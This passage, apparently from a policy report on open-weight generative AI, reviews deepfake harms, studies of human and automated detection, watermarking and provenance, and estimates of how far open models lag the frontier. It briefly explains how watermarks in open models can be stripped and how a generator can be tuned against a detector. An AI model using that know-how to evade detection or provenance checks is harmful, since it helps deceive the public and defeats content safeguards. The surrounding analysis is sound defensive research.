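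It is too early to say that the laws have failed, because the first half of 2026 included only six weeks of the American removal rule and none of the EU's labelling rules. Harm might also have risen further without any response, since the tools became better and easier to use. But if adaptation has reduced the harm per user, use has grown so much that total harm has still risen.

No comparable figures exist for cloned voices. Americans reported losing $2.7 billion to impostors in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024, but the FTC does not separate scams that used cloned voices from other impostor scams. In September 2026 the agency was still asking the public whether to update its impersonation rule to deal with platforms whose advertising systems help spread these scams.

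### Who bore the harm in the meantime

Women and girls suffered most of the harm. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI-generated images for which the IWF recorded the child's sex in 2025. In South Korea, teenagers and people in their twenties made up 92% of the victims. But teenage boys are the main targets of blackmail with sexual images, which AI can make easier.

Some victims had already been abused. A woman whom the IWF calls Olivia was sexually abused between the ages of three and eight, and photographs of the abuse have circulated ever since. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained models on those photographs to make new images of her, which anyone can download for free.

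Removal laws also leave much of the work to the victims. Under the American law, a person has to discover the image, find the right form on each platform and ask for its removal. Platforms must also remove known identical copies, but a slightly altered version may need another request. Elliston Berry's family spent months trying to get the images taken off Snapchat, which removed them only after a senator's office called the company.

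## Do people get better at judging synthetic media?

When Emad Mostaque released Stable Diffusion, he predicted that people would learn to assume suspicious pictures were computer-made. People could adapt in several ways, some more useful than others. They might get better at telling real from fake, or they might trust everything less, including what is genuine. They might also change their habits, for example by hanging up and calling back when a relative asks for money, however convincing the voice.

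Most experiments measure perception, and a single accuracy figure can mislead, because somebody who calls everything fake will catch every fake. Psychologists therefore combine two numbers into a sensitivity score:

d′ = z(share of fakes caught) − z(share of genuine items called fake)

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Someone who guesses scores 0, however suspicious they are.

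### Before the current generators

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5% (margin of error 48.9% to 62.1%), compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 62.1% for sound, 57.3% for video, 53.2% for still images and 52.0% for text, but the margin of error for each medium included 50%.

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 36 studies, covered only still pictures of faces. Accuracy was 56.1%, reliably above chance, and people judged real faces more accurately than fake ones. Both reviews include generators of different ages, so their averages don't show how well people would do now.

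Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs, the service apparently used to make the fake Biden call. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. The typical listener judged two different people with similar voices to be the same person in only about one pair in nine, so listeners weren't simply saying yes to everything.

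Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real. They recognised 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. But these listeners were concentrating, and a frightened grandparent on the phone might do worse. Clones have also improved since then. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes research in which clones sounded as realistic as recordings of people.

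### Videos and pictures from 2025 and 2026

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent test, because the same people judged new and older kinds of fake in one sitting. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched muted five-second clips of people talking. Some of the fakes came from seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Others came from two collections made largely with older methods, such as face swapping.

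The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the two older-style collections, but only 52.6% of the new ones. In each set, they mistook about a quarter of the genuine clips for fakes. By the formula above, sensitivity was about 1.35 and 1.13 for the older kinds of fake and 0.77 for the new ones. The volunteers were young and technically minded, and deepfakes had been around them for years, but whatever they had learned helped them much less with the latest videos.

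Viewers could not distinguish real clips from those that one open model, LTX 2.3, generated from the first frame of a real video. They called its clips fake 25.2% of the time and real clips fake 24.0% of the time. Detection software identified the generated clips comparatively easily, so the clips did contain traces of their origin that people could not see.

When every generator in this test worked from a text prompt alone, viewers recognized about 65% of the clips from the four hosted generators as fake, compared with 47% of those from the three open ones. The open models were therefore not the weak first version that gradual release is meant to provide. The comparison is rough because viewers gave only about 100 to 130 answers per generator and the hosted generators made no clips of official statements.

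Other recent results vary widely:

- Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% accuracy on a mix of real clips and clips from three current video generators.
- Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found 54% on pictures chosen to be difficult, half of them made with the hosted generator Midjourney.
- Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, found 78% on phone videos of everyday activities.
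- Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found 85% among 1,664 people who judged portraits, some of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

The 85% result is the best evidence for optimism. People who said they encountered AI images more often also scored somewhat higher, which is consistent with people learning from exposure. But the participants had chosen to play an online guessing game, and people who are already good at spotting AI images may also seek them out. Kim and Kim say their results don't show people improving over time. Comparing separate studies can't establish a trend either, because accuracy depends so much on which pictures the researchers pick.

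### Does practice help?

Gradual release resembles what psychologists call inoculation, which means showing people a weakened deception so that they resist the full-strength one later. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five short lessons on spotting fake images. They gave most of their 1,200 American participants one of the lessons, then had everyone judge 15 images. Two weeks later, they tested people again with new images.

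| Lesson | Fakes caught at once | Fakes caught two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| Tips with example pictures | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| A game of finding the errors | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Practice with right answers given | 60.0% | 63.6% |
| An explanation of how generators work | 64.5% | 64.0% |

Only the two sets of tips helped significantly at first, and no lesson had a significant effect after two weeks. A small lasting benefit is still possible, because the groups given tips remained about five points ahead and roughly a quarter of the participants had dropped out by then. The practice result matters most for the adaptation argument, because practice was the lesson closest to ordinary exposure, and it had no significant effect. It even gave people more help than ordinary exposure does, by telling them the right answer after each picture.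 Pavão also saw only limited improvement when people repeated the test.

The tips were to look for merged hands, floating saucers and wrong reflections. Newer generators make fewer of these mistakes, so the tips may be less useful even to people who remember them.

Training with faces has had mixed results too. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested about five minutes of training, in which people saw typical flaws and practised. Untrained volunteers caught 31% of the fakes, while a separate trained group caught 51%, partly because they were more willing to call any face fake. Average sensitivity, or the ability to tell fake faces from real ones, rose from −0.49, where fake faces looked more real than real ones, to −0.07, no better than guessing. Among people with exceptional face recognition, it rose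 from about 0 to 0.74.

Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* quotes a reviewer of that study, Meike Ramon, who objected that nobody had retested the volunteers later. Gray and colleagues do cite another programme whose effect lasted at least 20 days. The Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes a different approach, which directs people's attention to overall qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness. It improved everyone's performance, and these cues might stay useful for longer than lists of glitches. Both teams used faces from StyleGAN, an older family of generators.

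On average, deliberate help improves detection somewhat. Accuracy was 65.1% in the experiments that Diel and colleagues pooled on ways to improve detection, though some of those gave people AI assistance. But learning to spot fakes in one medium may not prepare people for another. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested both faces and voices in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* and found that the skill does not carry over from one to the other. Playing people examples of fake voices beforehand improved detection by less than 4%, according to Nautilus.

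### Trusting genuine material less

Warnings and training can both make people more likely to mistake real media for fake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, warned some people about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help them spot manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, an experiment with 184 people, a short lesson made people better at identifying fake faces but worse at identifying real ones.

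The tips tested by Geissler and colleagues may make people worse at recognising real images, although the researchers present them as safe in this respect. People who saw the illustrated tips recognised 80% of the real images, compared with 84% for people who had no lesson. The margin of error on this difference runs from a gain of about one percentage point to a loss of about nine.

Seeing a deepfake can also reduce trust in news generally. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less.

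Some of this doubt may be reasonable. Suppose a viewer as accurate as the volunteers in the DF26 test judges a clip to be genuine. If 1% of the clips they see are fake, the chance that this one is fake is about 0.6%. If half are fake, it is about 38%. As fakes spread, people should believe less of what they see, even if they haven't become better at spotting fakes. But the right amount of doubt depends on the source and on how common fakes are there. People can't learn either from a general warning, and a voter who responds to one by disbelieving genuine footage of a war crime is no better protected from deception than before.

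### The liar's dividend

General doubt also helps people with something to hide, who can benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake. This benefit is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some read a transcript, and in two experiments others watched the video. The politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

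The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with silence in the two experiments that included video.

| Evidence | Politician's claim | Feb 2021 | Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Nobody can know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text | Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video | Nobody can know what is true | No clear effect | No clear effect |
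| Video | Opponents are to blame | No clear effect | 0.14 |

False claims helped politicians when the reports about them were in text. In the 2021 experiment, a false claim cut the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to 32–34%, and across the experiments such claims worked even on supporters of the other party. With video, they worked in only one test out of four. The politicians' claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after a false claim than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the reporters were right.

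It's less clear how much of the dividend comes from fear of fakes. When Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial, the difference was too small to be reliable. Politicians benefited from denials long before deepfakes existed. The claim changed people's beliefs about the scandal itself in only some of the tests. In the last experiment, which asked the clearest question, 44% believed the politician had made the remark when the politician stayed silent, compared with about 35% after a false claim of misinformation.

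The video result matters most for the future, but it is also the least certain. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments, and the only successful lie about a video came in the later one. Growing familiarity with deepfakes might explain that, but so might the elections that had just taken place or differences between the two samples. If familiarity is the cause, exposure to better generators will make true videos easier to deny. Both experiments took place before the public had access to realistic video generators, so they can't show whether true videos are still as hard to deny as they were then.

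### Changing habits

Learning about synthetic media can change how people treat it even if they don't get better at detecting it. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, explaining how image generators work did not significantly improve detection, but it made people less willing to share the fakes they recognised. The experiment measured stated intentions rather than actual sharing, and the effect had disappeared two weeks later.

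Two frauds attempted in 2024 suggest that it helps to verify a caller's identity even when the face or voice is familiar. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong was suspicious of an email about a secret payment, but then joined a video call with what looked like colleagues, trusted their faces, and sent the criminals about $25 million. At Ferrari, an executive received a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive. The executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

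Another useful habit is to ask other people. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) examines r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members work out together whether something is genuine. As the title suggests, this may stop working as generators improve, but calling someone back on a known number should keep working.

There is much less evidence on how many people have taken up habits such as calling back to check who is speaking than on how well people judge clips in experiments. Some banks kept accepting voiceprints after journalists had fooled their systems, so exposure alone doesn't guarantee a change. Exposure to an open model isn't necessary either, since a bank can teach its customers to call back without anyone releasing a voice cloner.

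## Do open generators lead to better detectors?

In the DF26 experiment, detection programs fairly easily identified the open model's clips that viewers confused with real footage. Supporters of open release often argue that publishing a generator helps researchers build detectors for it. Much of the research on detection does rely on open models, but mostly on small or old ones, and the resulting detectors tend to do worse on newer generators, whether or not their weights are public.

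### What a builder can do with the weights

Most detectors are trained on many examples labelled "real" or "fake". A hosted generator can supply the fakes, but the provider charges for them and decides which settings users can change. Someone with a generator's weights can make as many examples as their computers allow, and knows exactly which model and settings produced each one. They can also change one setting at a time to see what traces it leaves in the output.

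Researchers can get far more images from open generators than from commercial ones. To build a training set for *Community Forensics*, Park and Owens (2024) downloaded 4,763 image generators from Hugging Face and made 1.9 million images with them. They also collected 15,000 images from 11 commercial generators.

Control over a generator also helps developers find a detector's weak spots. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a method that steers a generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then trains the detector on them. Across seven benchmarks, the method beat a recent leading one by 4.6% on average.

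With the weights, a detector builder can also compute the probability a model assigns to each word of a text, or run a finished image back through part of the generator. Both methods make it possible to detect fakes without training examples.

### Comparing two language models

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then picking one. Anyone with the weights can feed in a finished text and read off the probability of each token in it. The negative logarithm of that probability measures surprise: a certain token scores 0 and an unlikely one scores high. The average over a text of L tokens is its log-perplexity:

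log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token)

Human writing is usually harder for a language model to predict than machine writing, so the simplest detector flags any text that is easy to predict. But predictability also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a paragraph that GPT-4 wrote about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together, so the paragraph was hard enough to predict that it passed as human.

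Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this by estimating how surprising a machine's text would be in the same context. It uses two closely related models that divide text into the same tokens:

B = log PPL ÷ log X-PPL

The numerator is the log-perplexity of the text under one model. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, is the average surprise under that model if its sibling model had chosen each next token. A low ratio suggests a machine wrote the text.

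Suppose a sentence begins "The capybara studied the", and only three words could come next. The probabilities here are invented.

| Next word | Probability in model A | Probability in model B | Surprise under model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| stars | 50% | 60% | 0.51 |
| moon | 30% | 30% | 1.20 |
| grass | 20% | 10% | 2.30 |

If model A chose the word, the average surprise under model B would be 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 2.30, or about 1.08. In a ten-word text with the same three options at every word, a machine that picks the most likely option seven times, the second twice and the third once has an average surprise of 0.83. Dividing that by 1.08 gives a score of 0.77. A person who picks them four, four and two times has an average surprise of 1.15 and a score of 1.06. Hans and colleagues classify text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara paragraph had a log-perplexity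 of 2.20 against an expected level of about 3.0, so it scored 0.73 and the method correctly flagged it.

Hans and colleagues built the detector Binoculars from two small open models, Falcon-7B and a version of it trained to follow instructions. When set to wrongly flag only one human text in 10,000, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's samples across several kinds of writing. If 100 of 10,000 posts were synthetic, it would catch about 90 of them and wrongly flag about one human post, while OpenAI's GPT-2 detector would wrongly flag hundreds.

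These figures are for machine text that nobody has disguised. Binoculars also missed much of the machine text in languages that Falcon handles badly, such as Urdu, though researchers can adapt it to other languages, as *VietBinoculars* (2025) does for Vietnamese. It also flags as machine-written some famous human texts that models have memorised, such as the US Constitution, which scored 0.76.

The method needs each model's probabilities for every possible token, which hosted services generally don't provide. But it doesn't need the weights of the model that wrote the text. In another test, Binoculars caught about 90% of samples from GPT-4, a hosted model far stronger than Falcon. Hans and colleagues suspect this works because language models have similar designs and learn from much of the same web text. Researchers can also switch to newer pairs of open models, as *SPADE* (2026) does with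 small Llama and Qwen models. So this kind of detection depends on somebody publishing modest models, but publishing the strongest ones may add little.

### Running an image back through the generator

Stable Diffusion and many similar generators first produce a small, compressed version of a picture. A part called the decoder then expands it to full size. A matching encoder does the opposite, compressing a full-size picture. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, use this pair as a detector:

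1. The encoder compresses the suspicious image.
2. The decoder rebuilds it.
3. The program measures how far the rebuilt image differs from the original.

In symbols, the error for an image x is

Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where E is the encoder, D the decoder and d a measure of visual difference. An image that came out of the decoder is one the decoder can produce, so it survives the round trip almost intact. A photograph usually contains fine detail that the decoder can't reproduce exactly, so its error is larger. If nobody knows which generator made the image, the program tries several encoder–decoder pairs and keeps the smallest error.

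Ricker and colleagues tested 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of seven generators. The method ranked fakes above real images with an average precision of 0.992, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. Three of the seven generators were versions of Midjourney, a hosted service whose encoder and decoder are private. The method still detected Midjourney's images almost perfectly using the encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion 2, apparently because Midjourney used similar ones.

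That was partly luck. When the autoencoder didn't match the generator, performance could fall close to guessing. The autoencoder from Kandinsky 2.1, another open generator, scored as low as 0.54 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.1. Park and Owens later found that AEROBLADE struggled on a wider range of generators.

Ricker and colleagues also suggest that developers could publish only the encoder and decoder and keep the main network private. Detector builders would get the part they need, but nobody could use that part to generate pictures from a text prompt. If developers did this, reconstruction methods would no longer be a reason to publish a whole model.

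### Training on thousands of generators

Detectors that learn from examples often do well on the generators in their training data and badly on others. Park and Owens blamed a lack of variety in that data. Earlier training sets contained millions of images, but from at most 140 generators and usually fewer than 20. Theirs contained 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, most of them versions of Stable Diffusion that hobbyists had adapted.

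To separate the effect of generator variety from that of dataset size, they trained each detector on 100,000 images but varied the number of generators from 3 to 3,333. Performance rose steadily up to about 1,000 generators and then began to level off. It improved even on types of generator missing from the training images. Using different types of generator in training helped further.

The best detector, trained on thousands of generators, was 89.2% accurate on 21 generators it had never seen. Nine of these were hosted, including versions of DALL-E, Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly. A detector trained on an earlier set of eight generators was 81.8% accurate, and an older one, trained on a single generator, was barely better than guessing. This is the best evidence that open release improves detection, because no research group could have obtained thousands of generators from hosted providers.

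But open release also created part of the problem. Park and Owens point out that the thousands of adapted open models make detection harder, because small differences in how a model processes images can let its output go undetected. They also say their error rates are still too high for many critical uses, and advise against applying detectors trained on their data directly to real-world material.

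### From the laboratory to the internet

In 2024 the non-profit TrueMedia.org let journalists, and later the public, submit suspicious media for checking. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned those submissions and posts flagged on X into a test with 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

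On this collection, the average AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the academic tests for which researchers had reported results. One audio detector's AUC fell from almost 1.00 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The collection is harder than everyday media because people mostly submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, but those are also the items for which people need a detector.

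Chandra and colleagues then trained the same detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best accuracy rose to 75% for video and 86% for audio, close to the 78% and 89% achieved by the best commercial products. Image detectors improved much less, probably because there were too few images to learn from. No commercial detector reached 90%, the researchers' low estimate of what trained human analysts achieve. The audio results may be too high, because the team sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

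This experiment weakens the case for open weights, because the improvement came from training on examples that people had already posted online. Before that training, two video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora, a hosted product. Afterwards the gap was 5.4%. Detector builders need recent examples of what people are sharing, and they can collect many of them without downloading a generator.

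Other tests also found that detectors' laboratory scores don't carry over to real-world use. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites one test in which leading detectors performed close to chance on images that had fooled people, and another in which simple changes in quality defeated most freely available detectors.

### Do detectors trained on open generators catch hosted ones?

In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) ran one of the most direct tests. They made images with 33 open and 9 hosted generators, basing each prompt on a description of a real photograph so that detectors could not identify fakes by their subject matter. They trained detectors only on images from open generators and kept those from hosted generators for a set of especially difficult images. They also altered copies of the test images with up to five changes in sequence, such as compression,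 blurring and resizing.

On the standard test, the best trained detector had an AUC of 0.985. On the difficult images from open generators, after processing, the best score was 0.752. The best purpose-built detector without this training scored 0.550, close to guessing. A detector can also have a high AUC and still miss many fakes. On one generator, a detector with an AUC of about 0.92 caught only 35% of the fakes at its default threshold.

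Being hosted didn't by itself make a generator hard to detect. Detectors trained on the open generators did relatively well on Google's hosted Imagen 4 Ultra, but most struggled with two open models, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo.

The generator's age seems to matter more. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares a range of detectors on 33 generators that were absent from the paper's training images. The table shows the best accuracy any detector reached on eight of these generators.

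| Generator | Released | Access | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | Open | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | Open | 99.5% |
| Midjourney v5 | 2023 | Hosted | 98.5% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 2024 | Hosted | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | Open | 89.1% |
| Z-Image | 2025 | Open | 83.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 2025 | Hosted | 77.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2026 | Hosted | 76.4% |

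A platform would do worse than this, because it would have to choose a detector without knowing which generator made each picture. The figures count against the adaptation argument, which requires that responses to weak systems keep working against stronger ones. Researchers had four years to study Stable Diffusion 1.4 and learned to detect its images almost perfectly, but they are much worse at detecting images from the generators of 2025 and 2026.

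Many researchers still train detectors on images from old generators. *CoDA* (2026) describes a standard test in which detectors are trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ProGAN, a generator from 2017. In *Leveraging Arbitrary Data Sources for AI-Generated Image Detection Without Sacrificing Generalization* (2026), every detector in one comparison was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. On some of the 15 test sets, one detector missed almost all the fakes because it labeled nearly every image real.

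Hosted generators may be a bigger obstacle to detection in video. *TRACE* (2026) found that existing detectors did substantially worse on hosted video generators than on open ones, although its own method performed well on both.

Examples from one hosted generator don't necessarily help detect images from another either. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested detectors on fake scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana and from OpenAI's image generator. One detector trained on Nano Banana's figures was 97.57% accurate on them but only 28.40% accurate on OpenAI's. When the training data included both, average accuracy was 95.58%. This result didn't require the generators' weights, but the detector's builders would need new examples for the next generator.

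### Watermarks inside the model

Developers can make detection easier by adding an invisible watermark to everything their model produces. A hosted provider can do this on its own servers, where users can't interfere, but users of an open model run the software themselves. The original release of Stable Diffusion, for example, added its watermark after generating the image, and users could turn this off by disabling a single line of code.

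In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) put the mark into the weights instead. They first trained a program to read a hidden 48-bit message from an image. They then trained the generator's decoder for about another minute on one chip, until every picture it produced carried the developer's message. To check an image, the developer reads its 48 bits and counts how many match that message.

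In an unmarked image, each bit matches by chance half the time. If the developer requires at least 41 matches, about three in ten million unmarked images pass. With a stricter rule that allows one false alarm in a billion, the method detected 99% of marked images when they were unaltered and 84% when they were cropped to a tenth of their size.

This works well against ordinary editing, but people with the weights can change the model itself. The decoder adds the mark, so anyone with a compatible unmarked decoder can use that instead. They can also remove the mark with further training. Fernandez and colleagues found this hard to do without visibly damaging the pictures, but *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) set out to show that removal was possible. *GaussMarker* (2025) mentions a later design that marks the main network, which is harder to replace.

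Watermarks for text have the same weakness. The common method slightly favours a secret set of words each time the model chooses the next one, and anyone who runs the model can skip that step. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) instead builds the preference into the model's last layer. Its detector caught at least 99% of marked text while wrongly flagging 1% of other text. After the model was trained further to follow instructions, which many users do for harmless reasons, the detector caught only about 70% of its answers to instructions. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar decline in detection of its own mark, from 70% after 300 training steps to 37% after 1,500, with 5% false alarms.

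OpenStamp also works only if the developer keeps the unmarked weights private, so it can't help with models that are already public. The developer would run the detector as a hosted service, because publishing it would expose the mark. Watermarking can't identify output from the many open generators that never had a watermark.

### Can the same access defeat detectors?

Publishing generators and detectors also helps people who want to avoid detection. Someone who runs both on their own computer can privately test the generator's output and adjust the generator until the detector misses more of it. They need only a few fakes to get through, while a platform has to judge everything its users post. A hosted generator limits such adjustments, and its provider may notice them.

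Detection researchers take the risk of evasion seriously. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with people who can show that they work on deepfake detection or at a research institution. Hans and colleagues did not test Binoculars against people trying to fool it, and they make no promises about how it would perform. But secrecy also makes detectors harder to assess. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) used both Binoculars and a commercial detector, GPTZero, and noted that outsiders could learn little about how GPTZero works. That matters a great deal to a student accused of cheating because of a detector's result.

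It is hard to say how much deliberate evasion hurts detection, because the people who succeed at it don't publish their results. But detectors have serious trouble even without it. In the test by Gushchin and colleagues, the processing that pictures routinely undergo online brought many detectors close to guessing, and keeping weights private would not solve that problem.

### Proving where media came from

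Provenance standards record where a file came from, so they don't depend on detectors keeping up with generators. The best known is C2PA, from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded in 2021. When a supporting camera saves a photograph, it computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Editing software can add a record of each change and sign the result. Anyone can then check the signatures and see whether the file has changed since it was last signed.

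None of this requires a generator's weights, and it all keeps working as generators improve, because making a picture more realistic doesn't make a signature easier to forge. A hosted generator can sign its output as AI-made, which fits the labelling laws of the EU and China, but a person running an open model can leave the signature out.

Provenance records are better at protecting genuine media than at exposing fakes. A politician would find it harder to dismiss a video as fake if it carried a valid signature from a news agency's camera. But most genuine pictures have no such record, and a screenshot or an upload to a website can remove it, so a missing signature is very weak evidence that a picture is fake. A valid signature does not prove that the scene was genuine, since people can photograph a staged event. The equipment can also fail, as it did in 2025, when Nikon withdrew its signing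 certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that had not come from a camera that supports signing.

### How much does detection depend on open release?

Text detectors depend most on open models, because Binoculars and similar methods need token probabilities that hosted services rarely reveal. For images, open models made research much cheaper and gave researchers a variety of examples that no provider would have supplied. Detectors in 2026 would probably be worse without open models.

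But most of this benefit came from models far from the frontier. Two small language models were enough to detect most of GPT-4's text, and the training sets for image detectors came largely from hobbyists' versions of Stable Diffusion. A developer could support the same research by publishing older or smaller models, releasing only an encoder and decoder, or giving researchers cheap access to large numbers of labelled samples. Detectors need new examples for each new generator, but the people building them can get those from a hosted product or from what people post.

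Better detectors are therefore a reasonable argument for having some open models, but a weak one for publishing the weights of each new generator. Detectors also tend to lag behind the generators in use. Researchers can now recognise almost every picture made by the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, but platforms have to deal with the generators people use today.

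## Can institutions keep pace with AI releases?

Lawmakers took a median of three and a half years to respond to open image generators, and detection researchers are still catching up with the generators of 2025. Both groups might do better against the next dangerous capability if they started work before it became widely available. Helen Toner calls the warning period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that policy on AI misuse should focus on using it well.

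### Helen Toner's argument

Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agreed that AI could soon help such people carry out massive attacks, but thought a permanent lockdown would fail because of how costs change.

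Matching any fixed level of AI ability gets cheaper every year, even as training the best model in the world gets more expensive. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid stays just as dangerous after better models appear, and more people can afford one each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch almost everybody and would still miss people. By Toner's estimate, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that measures AI progress, suggests that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier even sooner, within a year.

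Restricting access therefore only buys time. Toner's examples of how to use that time are mostly large public projects:

- Against hacking, governments could teach the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure what is coming and help them change their practices. Software companies could build the best available AI into common defensive tools before attackers have anything similar.
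- Against engineered diseases, governments could make DNA suppliers screen their orders, pay for vaccines and antivirals that work on many pathogens, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

Toner offers these as sketches and says that experts would have better ones. Few of them need AI at all.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, as they do when they keep a frontier model private and an open equivalent follows months later. Researchers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning, for instance through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving meaningful help.

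In symbols, the buffer is

B = F + L

where F is the forecast lead, from a credible forecast of the capability to the first frontier model that has it, and L is the lag from that model to an open one with the same ability. The response takes

R = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out

If R is longer than B, society is exposed for R − B.

Toner warns that the approach may fail if AI advances very fast. Several new threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval. If that happens, Toner says, "I don't particularly like our chances". Somebody might also find a technique that makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and L would then be zero for that ability. Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of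 problem.

### How far behind are open models?

Several groups have tried to measure L. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a general index of capability. It also has a separate index for hacking, and Barry reports the result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete as its measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score.

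| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| AISI, hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | Two open models of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
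| Raschka, general index | 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they define catching up differently. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the estimated lag rose from four months to six.

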